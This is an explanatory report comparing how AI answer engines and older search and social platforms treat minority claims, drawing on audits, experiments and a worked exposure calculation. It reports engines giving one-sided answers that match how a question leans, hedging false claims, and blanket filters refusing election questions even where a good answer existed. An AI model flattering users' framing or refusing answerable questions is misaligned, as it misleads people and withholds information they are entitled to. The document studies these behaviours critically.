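# Downranking versus refusal: how AI answer engines treat minority claims

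## What are downranking and refusal, and what counts as a minority claim?

An answer engine uses a language model (software that has learned to write from very large amounts of text) to write its own answers to questions, usually after searching the web. Answer engines include chatbots with a search function and AI summaries, the machine-written answers above a search engine's links. Google's AI Overview is probably the most familiar. More than two billion people see it, according to a company figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

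A traditional search engine returns a list of pages for the user to read. Search companies could therefore handle a claim they thought false or harmful fairly mildly, by moving the pages that made it further down the list. This is called downranking, or demotion. The pages stay available, but fewer people see them. An answer engine writes a single reply, which either includes a claim or leaves it out. Its bluntest option is refusal, which means openly stating that it will not answer or giving a stock reply that avoids the question.

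The choice matters most for minority claims, which are claims that most relevant experts or institutions do not accept. "Minority" refers to how few people hold the claim, not to minority groups. Many minority claims are wrong, but nobody has checked some of them, and a few turn out to be right.

### How an answer engine produces an answer

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic design of an answer engine. The engine retrieves documents that probably contain the answer and combines them with the user's question in a prompt. A language model then uses the prompt to write a self-contained answer, with citations that link statements to sources. Commercial products add a decision step at the start and safety checks around the model.

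An answer engine first decides whether to answer at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a summary should appear where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google tries not to show summaries on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them on breaking news. It also limits them in data voids, which are search topics where reliable pages are so scarce that unreliable ones dominate. Google's *AI features and your website* states that the summaries "often don't trigger."

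Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, against 9.5% for the rest. The rate also varied by topic, from 7.5% for politics to 26.6% for health and 39.9% for science. So someone who types "vaccines autism" may well get a list of links, while someone who types the full question gets a summary. Google sometimes displays a notice that no AI Overview is available for the search, which amounts to a refusal. Without the notice, the user sees an ordinary results page and has no reason to think that anything was withheld.

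The next step is retrieval, in which the engine finds and ranks the pages it will read. According to Google's current guide for website owners, its AI features use the company's core ranking systems to fetch pages from the search index. The model also writes extra searches, which Google calls query fan-out. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Demotion and removal take effect at this step, because a page that ranks badly is less likely to reach the model through Google's search, and a page outside the index cannot. Search position doesn't fully determine which sites are cited, though. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, which query fan-out could explain.

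A company or government can also restrict the pool of sources directly. Gounder (2026) reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the White House launched a chatbot called America.gov in late September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources." A rule like this determines much of what an answer can include before the model starts writing.

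The model then writes the answer, and it can leave a claim out, soften it, or present it alongside other positions. It also draws on information from its training, and Venkit and colleagues note that developers have had limited success in making models rely only on the supplied documents. A claim can therefore be missing because the search never found it, because the ranking put it too low, or because the model had it in the prompt and didn't use it, and the user gets the same answer in each case.

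Design choices and standing instructions also shape how the answer is written. Google introduced AI Mode, its more conversational search product, as an experiment in March 2025, and said it had designed the product to avoid responses that might seem to take a position on a disputed topic. In the same document, Google warned of two side effects. If most of the web favors one view, the answer may favor it too, and a comparison may make two unequal things look equivalent.

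The last piece is the safety layer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, distinguish "active" moderation, where a separate filter blocks the model's output, from "passive" moderation, where the company retrains the model to behave differently. Their reading of the code behind Microsoft's Copilot suggests that the company added an active filter for election questions in May 2024. Users who triggered it saw a stock message: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results." A filter like this replaces whatever the model would have written, even a good answer. Refusals can also come from the model's own training, and their wording then tends to vary more.

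### The older measures and the newer ones

Before answer engines, search companies and social platforms mostly handled dubious claims with three measures. Demotion lowers a source or claim in a ranking but leaves it available. A label is a notice on content or results that warns of doubt or adds context. Removal makes content impossible to find on the service.

Platforms can demote content to different degrees. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022), which calls demotion "reduction," explains that YouTube's recommendation system first gathers a few hundred candidate videos for a user and then ranks them. The company can let a dubious video into the candidate pool but rank it low, so that it may still surface for someone whose interests match it closely. Or it can keep the video out of the pool, so that it never appears in the user's recommendations, though a direct link still works. It can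 also apply either method to only some users.

A separate set of terms describes answers. Omission means leaving a claim, source or fact out of an answer without saying so. (Xu and colleagues instead use "omitted" for a statement in an AI Overview that the cited pages don't support.) Hedging means using wording such as "may" or "some evidence suggests" to make a statement less certain. Balanced presentation means setting out more than one position. An evidence-weighted answer does this and also indicates how strong the evidence for each position is. False balance means presenting a well-supported position and a poorly supported one as equally credible.

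| Treatment | What the user sees | Can the user tell? | Can the user still reach the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion (links and feeds) | Other items first; the claim far down or absent from recommendations | Rarely, because it leaves no mark | Yes, with a direct link or a determined search |
| Omission (answers) | A complete-looking answer without the claim | Only if they already know what is missing | Not in the answer; perhaps through a follow-up question or the links |
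| Label (links and feeds) | The content with a notice attached | Yes | Yes |
| Hedging (answers) | A statement in softened wording | They see the wording, but not the reason for it | Yes, if the answer states it |
| Removal (links and feeds) | A gap, an error page or nothing | Often, if they go looking for the item | Not on that service |
| Refusal (answers) | A statement that the engine will not answer, or a stock reply | Usually | Not in the answer; they have to look elsewhere |
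| Balanced presentation (answers) | The claim beside other positions | Yes, though not which positions the engine left out | Yes |

The table pairs similar practices: demotion with omission, labels with hedging, and removal with refusal. Balanced presentation has no close older counterpart, unless the list of links itself counts as one. The practices in each pair are only roughly equivalent, and they differ in important ways.

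Demotion and omission are both hard to notice. Gillespie points out that reducing a post's reach leaves no trace, unlike deleting it, which leaves a visible gap. But a demoted page still has its arguments and sources intact for anyone who finds it, whereas omission removes the claim from what may be the only text the user reads. Omission is also a harder problem for epistemic autonomy (a person's ability to form beliefs through their own assessment of reasons and sources), since people can't check a claim they don't know is missing.

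Refusal is cruder than removal in one respect, because an engine that refuses a question about a miracle cure also withholds the evidence against it. A platform can remove a video about the cure and leave up medical pages on the same subject.

A platform attaches a label to something another person wrote, and readers can see where the original ends and the warning starts. A hedge, by contrast, is part of the answer engine's own sentence. Answer engines carry labels too, but these tend to be very general. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes," which applies to every answer and so doesn't help readers judge any particular one.

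The European Union's Digital Services Act counts both demotion and removal as content moderation, but its definition covers material that a service's users provide. Stanusch and colleagues observe that extending it to text a chatbot writes is "not self-evident."

### Four kinds of minority claim

Experts can decline to accept a claim for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep four cases apart.

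Some claims contradict strong evidence. The standard example is the claim that vaccines cause autism, a link researchers have looked for many times and have not found. Other claims are untested. Suppose a company says its new herbal blend shortens colds, and nobody has run a trial. Doctors don't accept the claim, but they have no results against it either.

A claim can also be in live dispute among experts. Most astronomers think that unseen dark matter explains the way galaxies rotate, while a small group of working physicists argues in the journals that the law of gravity needs changing instead. The minority here has the same training and the same data as the majority. And some claims rest on values. Venkit and colleagues had participants put questions such as "Why should zoos not exist?" to three answer engines. Facts about animal welfare and conservation bear on that, but no study could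 settle it. (The engines didn't handle such questions very well: 50 to 80% of their answers to charged debate questions were one-sided and agreed with the way the question leaned.)

Engines can go wrong when a topic mixes these kinds of claim, as real topics often do. A "15-minute city" is a planning model in which residents live close to shops, schools and work, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they want one. A conspiracy theory makes the false factual claim that the plans are a global elite's scheme to monitor and control residents. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents a study in which Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam collected AI Overviews on the subject for a week in January 2026. In 12.5% of them, the false claims appeared as one side of a legitimate debate. On "chemtrails," the much older theory that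 aircraft trails are a secret weather programme, the overviews rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. A plausible explanation is that the overviews treated the false claim about 15-minute cities as debatable because there is a real debate about the planning model.

### One question, five answers

"Do vaccines cause autism?" is a useful test because the evidence is so one-sided. In UNifeed's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025), the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) recalls a 1998 study in *The Lancet* that claimed to show a link and turned out to be fraudulent. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) reports that its vaccine safety committee reviewed the question several times between 2002 and 2012 and never found support for a causal link. The committee examined 31 newer studies in November 2025 and reached the same conclusion, according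 to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, describes a more recent study of health records that found no evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine raises the risk of an autism diagnosis when children receive it before age two.

Institutions are no longer unanimous, though. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) recorded. But Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported in August 2026 that the research led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had not yet found anything linking the two. The fact-checkers Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, list Kennedy's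 account of the science on autism and vaccination among the interview's false, misleading or baseless claims. An engine that assumes official sources are reliable can therefore retrieve official pages that contradict each other. America.gov is in a worse position because its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs and it promises to use nothing from outside government.

The following answers are invented illustrations. No answer engine produced them.

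- Refusal: "I can't help with questions about this topic. Please consult a medical professional."
- Omission: "Vaccines protect children against serious diseases such as measles. Doctors recommend following the standard schedule."
- Vague hedging: "The relationship between vaccines and autism is complex, and some questions may remain."
- False balance: "Some experts believe vaccines cause autism, while others disagree. Both sides cite research, so parents should weigh the arguments."
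- Evidence-weighted answer: "No; large studies in several countries have looked for a link and found none, and the 1998 paper that claimed one was fraudulent. The CDC changed its website in 2025 to suggest a possible link, but a WHO review that year again found no causal connection."

Every statement in the omission answer is true, but the answer doesn't address the parent's question. A flat "No" would be a subtler omission. It would be correct but leave out the CDC's change of position, and a parent who had seen the CDC page might conclude that the engine was hiding something.

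KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported hedged answers from real chatbots in an early test. The chatbots sometimes described the accuracy of a false statement as complicated instead of calling it false. A single user ran the test, and KFF warned against generalising from it. Other early answers were direct. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as replying that there is "no credible scientific evidence to support the claim."

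The false-balance answer and the evidence-weighted answer both mention two positions, but only the second gives the reader a way to choose between them. Psychologists have run experiments on how much that difference changes what people believe. The weaker wordings mislead here because of the kind of claim this is, but they would be fair for other claims. "Some questions may remain" would be fair for the herbal blend, and "people disagree, so weigh the arguments" would be fair for zoos.

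### What an audit can find out

Most of what outsiders know about these treatments comes from audits, in which researchers send planned queries to a system and classify the responses, for instance as refusals, correct answers or unsupported ones. Stanusch and colleagues changed one element of a prompt at a time, swapping "US election" for "EU election," and repeated each version because chatbots don't give the same reply every time. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser for each query so earlier searches couldn't affect the results.

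Failure rates depend on which queries researchers choose. Xu and colleagues took theirs from Google's lists of trending searches, which gives a rough picture of what ordinary users meet. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 test in which researchers asked chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, in wording that deliberately pushed the models towards misinformation. This is a sensible way to find weak points but a poor guide to how often a typical user gets a bad answer, so the two studies' failure rates shouldn't be compared directly.

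An audit also can't establish what a company intended. Xu and colleagues think the low rate of summaries on politics suggests undisclosed editorial discretion at Google. They may be right, but people may also search for politics by typing names instead of questions, and many political searches concern breaking news, where Google has said that summaries may not appear. The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. An audit also doesn't show how an answer affects the person who reads it. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, goes further, arguing that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences. Experiments can fill part of that gap by showing people different answers and then asking what they believe, although a short experiment doesn't closely reproduce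 a parent's decision about a vaccine.

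## What did demotion, labels and removal achieve before answer engines?

Researchers studied demotion, labels and removal for several years before answer engines became common. Most of their data come from 2017 to 2024, and some of the companies have since changed their policies. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. The older studies are still useful because they show how each measure can affect what people see and believe.

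### How demotion works

A recommendation system ranks items by a score built from many signals, such as how recent an item is and how people with similar interests responded to it. Demotion adds a negative signal to that score. Deciding which items to demote is the difficult part, because no company can pay people to check every video or post.

According to Gillespie, YouTube has thousands of independent workers rate videos and encourages them to search Google to find out how false a video's claims are. Their manual is the same one Google gives to the people who evaluate its search results. Engineers use the ratings to train a classifier, software that learns to sort items from examples. The classifier can then score millions of videos that no rater has seen, and YouTube is less likely to recommend videos with bad scores. Facebook seems to have taken a simpler approach, reusing the classifiers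 it already had for removal. It removes posts with very high scores and reduces the reach of posts that score a little lower.

A classifier trained on raters' judgments also reproduces their mistakes. If raters treat an untested remedy the same way as a disproven one, the classifier will probably do so too, on a much larger scale.

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. It could instead have changed the rules and deleted the videos. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered one reason for not doing this. He argued that people engage more with content the closer it gets to the limit of what is allowed, wherever the company sets that limit, so a stricter rule would only move the problem. Gillespie isn't convinced that people behave this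 way. He also heard more pragmatic reasons in informal conversations with platform employees. Demotion causes fewer political fights than deletion, and it works on content that changes quickly or that a company "knows" is bad but can't easily define. He adds that a platform can keep earning advertising money from people who seek the material out.

The flexibility can both help and hurt minority claims. A company usually has to point to a rule when it removes a claim, and people can dispute that rule, but it may never have to state one when it demotes a claim. When Gillespie was writing in 2022, the platforms' transparency reports didn't cover demotion, and only Facebook had spelled out its policy in any detail.

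Even a platform that reports honestly would find it hard to measure how much demotion reduces a post's reach. A post's audience tomorrow depends partly on who happened to see it today, so there is no normal reach to compare a demoted post with. YouTube said in 2019 that its changes had cut US viewing of borderline videos by an average of 70%, counting only viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Outsiders had almost no way to check the figure, because YouTube's own system decided which videos were borderline.

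### What reached the first page of search results

Outsiders can't see a demotion signal, but they can compare what different search engines return for the same query. *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* (Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2021) compared Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. Automated browsers in Ohio, California and London entered six queries in March 2021 and again in May. Three named conspiracy theories ("flat earth," "new world order" and "qanon"), and three named subjects that attract them ("9/11," "illuminati" and "george soros"). Two coders then read the 375 different pages that appeared on the first page of results and recorded whether each promoted a conspiracy theory, debunked it, mentioned it without taking a side, or didn't mention it.

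Google was the only engine that kept promoting pages almost entirely out of its first page. The exception was a small share of the results for "new world order" in the two US locations in May. On Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, between a quarter and a half of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted the theories, depending on the date and place. Yandex did worse. (Yahoo and DuckDuckGo get some of their results from Bing, so this wasn't really a test of five independent engines.)

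Google stood out because more of its results didn't mention a conspiracy theory at all. For most queries, it returned about the same share of debunking pages as its competitors. So a person looking up George Soros on Google was less likely to run into the conspiracy theories about him, but not much more likely to learn why they are wrong. Leaving a theory out of an answer has a similar effect.

Urman and colleagues suggest that Google's active efforts against misinformation explain the gap, and note that its guidelines for raters discuss conspiracy theories, including those about 9/11. This is plausible, but search engines differ in many other ways that could affect the results.

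The false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election was a harder test because it was constantly in the news and a former president was promoting it. *Googling the Big Lie* (de León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) simulated 360 users on 13 March 2021, divided equally between Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and between the same three locations. They entered eleven queries on the engines' news search pages. Coders then sorted the articles that dealt with the fraud claim.

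| Treatment of the fraud claim | Google | DuckDuckGo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why it is false | 48% | 32% | 25% |
| Says it is false or unsupported, without explaining | 35% | 38% | 45% |
| Mentions it without checking it | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| Supports it | 3% | 12% | 6% |
| Number of articles | 496 | 370 | 216 |

Nine of the queries used the vocabulary of people who believed the claim, such as "sharpie marker ballot arizona," which refers to a theory that officials gave Republicans marker pens to spoil their ballots. The other two were broad and brought up more supporting articles, although the researchers had expected fewer. "Voter fraud 2020" was among the worst queries on Bing and DuckDuckGo, and "dead votes 2020 elections" was among the worst on Google. The movement's slogan, "stopthesteal," produced no supporting articles.

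These results don't support a general rule about broad queries. "Voter fraud 2020" brought up almost nothing but corrections on Google, "dead votes 2020 elections" did well on the other two engines, and one niche query, the title of a film by a Trump ally, did badly on both of those. The numbers are also small, with only 16 supporting articles on Google in total. Still, the audit shows that people could come across the claim through an ordinary search, without knowing the insiders' language.

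Both audits date from the spring of 2021, and each engine has changed its ranking many times since, so the results don't show what a search returns today. They are still a useful baseline for answer engines, which researchers compared directly with search results in 2026.

### What searching did to belief

Counting pages can't show whether the rankings changed anyone's mind, but Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman examined this more directly in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024). They showed 3,196 people mock search pages with ten results about COVID-19, and shuffled the accurate results for each person. The odds that someone would click on an accurate result fell by 16% with each step down the page, but its position made no difference to how trustworthy people thought it was.

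So demotion probably works by reducing how many people open a page. Someone who does reach the page may not take its low position as a warning. In the same experiments, only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked on it, and its presence didn't damage trust in the accurate results below it. But the false results were fairly blatant (one type claimed that COVID-19 was a hoax), and the participants leaned liberal and mostly supported vaccination. More plausible falsehoods or a different group of people might have led to more clicks or less trust.

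People also use search engines to check stories they have already seen, and this can make them more likely to believe false ones. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments with popular news articles. In the first four, they encouraged people to search online before judging an article, then compared their verdicts with those of people who weren't encouraged to search, or with their own verdicts before searching. Professional fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. Searching made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The increase persisted when the researchers repeated the test three to six months after the articles were published, when fact-checks had had time to appear.

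In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to "false."

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. About 38% of people who searched for a false article saw at least one unreliable news site among the results, compared with 15% of people who searched for a true one. The rise in belief was concentrated among people whose results included a good number of unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched, but they weren't clearly less likely to believe it either. Reliable results seem to have kept searching from increasing belief, without correcting many people. This is only a correlation, because people's search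 terms affected the quality of their results.

When people pasted a false article's headline or web address into a search engine, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine." Of the searches that included both words, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

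In the election audit, by contrast, insiders' phrases did relatively well, probably because journalists had written plenty of articles about Arizona's marker pens by March 2021, so searches for the phrase led to their work. Reliable outlets had little reason to write about an "engineered" famine. A search engine can demote bad pages only if it has something better to put above them, and in a data void it often doesn't.

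Searching did not make things worse in every study. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched online. This study was much smaller than the one by Aslett and colleagues, and it used videos instead of news articles. Still, Aslett and colleagues' results don't establish that searching always backfires. The effect more likely depends heavily on what the search returns.

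In the first three experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching online raised the share of people who believed true stories from low-quality outlets by 8 to 12 percentage points. A list of links can therefore help people recognise when a disreputable site is right. An engine that demotes whole sites, regardless of the quality of each article, might lose some of that benefit.

### Warnings above the results

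Google responded to data voids with a banner at the top of the page, warning users that some results might not contain reliable information on the topic. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied how often this banner appeared in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They gathered 1.4 million queries from social media posts urging people to search for something, and ran all of them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

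The banner appeared on only 0.021% of the queries in the first round (301 of them), 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Over the same period, the average quality of the sites in the results barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the queries that had triggered the banner still returned low-quality sites, but without a warning. Robertson and colleagues infer that Google dropped the banner around August 2024, a few months before a US presidential election. They found no sign that another warning had replaced it.

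While the banner was in use, it appeared inconsistently. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty produced the banner every time, and 90 produced it only sometimes. Two people searching for the same thing on the same day could therefore get different advice about whether to trust the results.

The low-quality banner was also easy to avoid, because it never appeared when users restricted a Google search to one website by adding "site:" and the site's address. Some posts in the sample used this method to send people to sites with the lowest possible quality score. Google has said it respects users' choice to seek out low-quality content, which is reasonable when users type the restriction themselves but less convincing when they click on a search that a stranger has set up.

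Robertson and colleagues trained a model on the pages that got a banner, and estimated that 29 to 58 times as many pages deserved one. That estimate depends on their model, but a simple cutoff based on site quality gave a similar answer. Google appears to have preferred missing bad pages to putting banners on good ones.

That caution may have been sensible, because general warnings can have side effects. In their third experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues put banners above search results on COVID-19 questions that medical sources hadn't settled. A banner about the unknown reputation of the sources lowered people's trust in accurate results, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it also lowered trust in false ones. Readers can't tell from a page-wide warning which results to doubt, so it isn't surprising that some doubt the accurate ones.

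### Labels on individual posts

Labels on individual posts have a better record. Martel and Rand reviewed earlier research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023) and concluded that such labels generally reduce both belief in false posts and their spread. In 2021 and 2022, they tested whether this holds for people who distrust fact-checkers, who in the United States tend to be on the political right. They ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, who judged true and false headlines either with warnings on most of the false ones or with no warnings (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024).

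The warnings cut belief in the false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. They were less effective among people with little trust in fact-checkers, but they didn't backfire, reducing belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. Martel and Rand suggest, as one possible explanation, that people may respect fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check. If so, people can accept a correction while still suspecting the fact-checker of bias.

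Labels also affect posts that don't carry one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, explain why with a model of how a reasonable person would update their beliefs. In a simplified example, a reader thinks half of all headlines are false, and believes that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and never make a mistake. Out of 100 headlines, the checkers would label 20 as false. Of the remaining 80, 50 are true, so the reader should now give an unlabelled headline a 62.5% chance of being true instead of 50%, even though fact-checkers may never have examined it.

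The researchers tested this on 5,271 people in 2017, using the "disputed" label that Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 when none had labels. When some had labels, the average fell to 0.187 for the labelled ones and rose to 0.229 for the unlabelled ones. Both changes are small, and the rise was about a third the size of the fall. But unlabelled falsehoods usually far outnumber labelled ones in a real news feed, so the total effect could be worse than these averages suggest.

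In a second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would share each headline. The label was bolder, with the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture.

| Headline | Would share |
|---|---|
| False, in a group that saw no labels | 29.8% |
| False, with a "FALSE" stamp | 16.1% |
| False but unstamped, where other headlines had "FALSE" stamps | 36.2% |

When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the unwanted effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. People no longer had a reason to assume that an unstamped headline had passed a check. A platform would have to verify a great many true posts to copy this. The method also fits minority claims badly, because an untested claim is not known to be true or false and would need a third stamp.

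The wording of a label also matters. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared bare flags with short notes that explained why a post was misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for a flag from experts, 0.57 for a flag from other users and 0.63 for an explanatory note. Both Biden and Trump supporters trusted the notes more than the flags, though the gain was larger for Biden supporters. An earlier study of Twitter by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found that labels on the whole didn't change how people interacted with posts, but that well-explained ones could reduce interaction.

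The Twitter result is a useful check on the experiments, where people look at a dozen or more headlines because they were asked to. On a real feed, many users probably scroll past a label without reading it. There is also some evidence of a broader drawback. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but could also make people more suspicious of accurate information.

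### Downranking and removal on Facebook

Facebook demoted whole accounts as well as single posts. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two false stories within 90 days made an account a "repeat offender," which could reduce the reach of everything it posted. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent and colleagues (2022) tried to detect this penalty from outside the company, using data from 2019 to 2021. They couldn't get view counts, so they measured engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions).

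Median engagement per article fell by 41 to 47% for websites during the periods when they appeared to be repeat offenders. The drop was smaller for Facebook groups. Median engagement per post fell by 31% in groups that the researchers identified from fact-checks, and by 16% in groups whose administrators had complained publicly about being demoted.

However, total engagement with these groups' posts showed no downward trend during 2021. This may be partly because the penalty was temporary, and an administrator could end it early by deleting the false post, as Facebook's notice explained. The groups that had complained also didn't start posting better material. Low-credibility sites made up about 10% of their links both before and after the notice. Demotion may still have worked, since engagement might have grown without it. But a company could publish a large drop in engagement per post even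 when the audience isn't shrinking.

In late 2020, Facebook went further and began removing false claims about vaccines. In *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) tracked about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups between November 2019 and February 2022. They used posts from before the policy to forecast what would have happened without it, then compared the forecast with what did happen.

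By this measure, the number of posts fell by 51% on anti-vaccine pages and by 63% in anti-vaccine groups, but engagement did not consistently fall with them. On the pages, it averaged 37% below the forecast but repeatedly returned to the expected range. In the groups, it ended up 52% above the forecast.

Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Facebook's design. Administrators of anti-vaccine pages linked to each other's pages, so followers who lost one could easily find another. These links became less common after the policy started but were back to the forecast level by June 2021. Among the anti-vaccine posts that remained, claims about severe side effects and deaths from COVID-19 vaccines took up a much larger share than forecast. Some of the increase followed the news, since the vaccines were just becoming available, but the topic grew more on anti-vaccine pages than the matching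 topic did on pro-vaccine pages.

Posts on pro-vaccine pages fell by 26% too, which the researchers consider an unintended result of the policy. If they are right, Facebook probably deleted a good deal of accurate information as well as false information. But the gap between the forecast and the actual number of posts could have other causes, and a post that supports vaccination isn't necessarily accurate. Posts in pro-vaccine groups did not fall significantly. Removal is riskier still when the evidence is unsettled. In 2021, for example, Facebook briefly banned claims that COVID-19 was man-made.

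### Exposure, belief and knowledge

None of the studies measured whether demotion or removal on Facebook changed what people believed, and the label experiments can't show how many people would have seen the false posts outside the experiments.

| Measure | Exposure to the claim | Belief | Did users know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in search | Very low on Google's first page in 2021, higher on other engines | Rank didn't affect trust in accurate results; poor results went with more belief in false stories | No |
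| Google's low-quality banner | Results stayed in place | Not measured for this banner; a similar one lowered trust in accurate results | Yes, on the few pages that had it |
| Labels on posts | Posts stayed up, but people were less willing to share them | Fell for labelled posts; rose slightly for unlabelled ones | Yes, if they noticed the label |
| Downranking on Facebook | Engagement per post or article fell by 16 to 47%, with no lasting fall in the total | Not measured | Group administrators did; ordinary readers generally didn't |
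| Removal on Facebook | Far fewer anti-vaccine posts, but engagement recovered | Not measured | Followers could notice that a page had gone |

Facebook's notices to group administrators are an exception to the secrecy that Gillespie describes, and they show that a platform can choose to tell people about demotion. But members learned of the penalty only if an administrator posted about it, and other users had no way to know that Facebook was showing them less from a group. On other platforms, most people who suspected demotion had to guess. Gillespie complains that the best evidence still came from surveys of users who thought it had happened to them.

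## What happens to a downranked claim when links become one answer?

Suppose a search engine moves a page from third place to eighth. Fewer people will read it, but it is still on the first page of results, and anyone who scrolls down can open it. If an answer engine runs the same search and reads only the top five pages, the same demotion means the page can no longer influence the answer. For a user who reads only the answer, this has the same effect as removing the page from the results.

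### Calculating exposure

A claim's exposure is how often users meet it. For a list of links, it is the chance that a user examines each rank, summed over the ranks where the claim appears:

exposure = sum of p(k) over every rank k where the claim appears

Here p(k) is the chance that a user examines the result at rank k. The idea that attention depends on position long predates answer engines. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits Joachims, Dupret and their colleagues with the foundational models of attention and clicks in traditional search. p(k) falls quickly down the list. Studies cited in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that users rarely look past the tenth result and often stop at the third.

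The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, 1,000 people run the same search, and only one page makes the claim. With the answer engine, 900 of them read the answer. The engine reads the top five pages, and an answer based on those pages includes the claim half the time.

| Rank of the page | Chance that a user examines it | Users who meet the claim in a list of ten links | Users who meet the claim in the answer |
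|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 900 | 450 |
| 2 | 75% | 750 | 450 |
| 3 | 60% | 600 | 450 |
| 4 | 45% | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 35% | 350 | 450 |
| 6 | 25% | 250 | 0 |
| 7 | 20% | 200 | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | 150 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 8% | 80 | 0 |

In the list, moving the page from third to eighth place cuts its exposure from 600 users to 150. If the page in fifth place made the claim too, the original exposure would be 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95 per user, or 950 meetings among 1,000 people. (Some people would examine both pages, so fewer than 950 people would have met the claim.)

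The chance that a user sees the claim in the engine's answer is the product of three chances: that the user reads the answer, that the engine reads the page, and that the answer includes the claim. For a page in third place, this is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 450 of 1,000 users. For a page in eighth place, the chance that the engine reads it is zero, so no users see the claim.

Demotion therefore has different effects in the two systems. In the list of links, a page loses some readers with each step down. In the answer engine, the claim keeps all its readers as the page falls from first place to fifth, then loses them all if the page falls to sixth. The answer can also increase exposure. If it always included the claim, 900 people would see it, compared with the 600 who would have examined the page in third place.

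An AI summary has the ordinary links underneath, so some users can still find a downranked page. If 200 of the 1,000 users went on to the links and examined them in the usual way, 30 would reach the page in eighth place.

### Real engines don't stop at the fifth page

The five-page cutoff is a simplification, since real engines retrieve different numbers of pages. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI systems in September 2025. Perplexity's Sonar retrieved 14 pages per query on average, and AI Overviews retrieved nine. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could choose whether to search averaged less than one, because it usually answered from its training.

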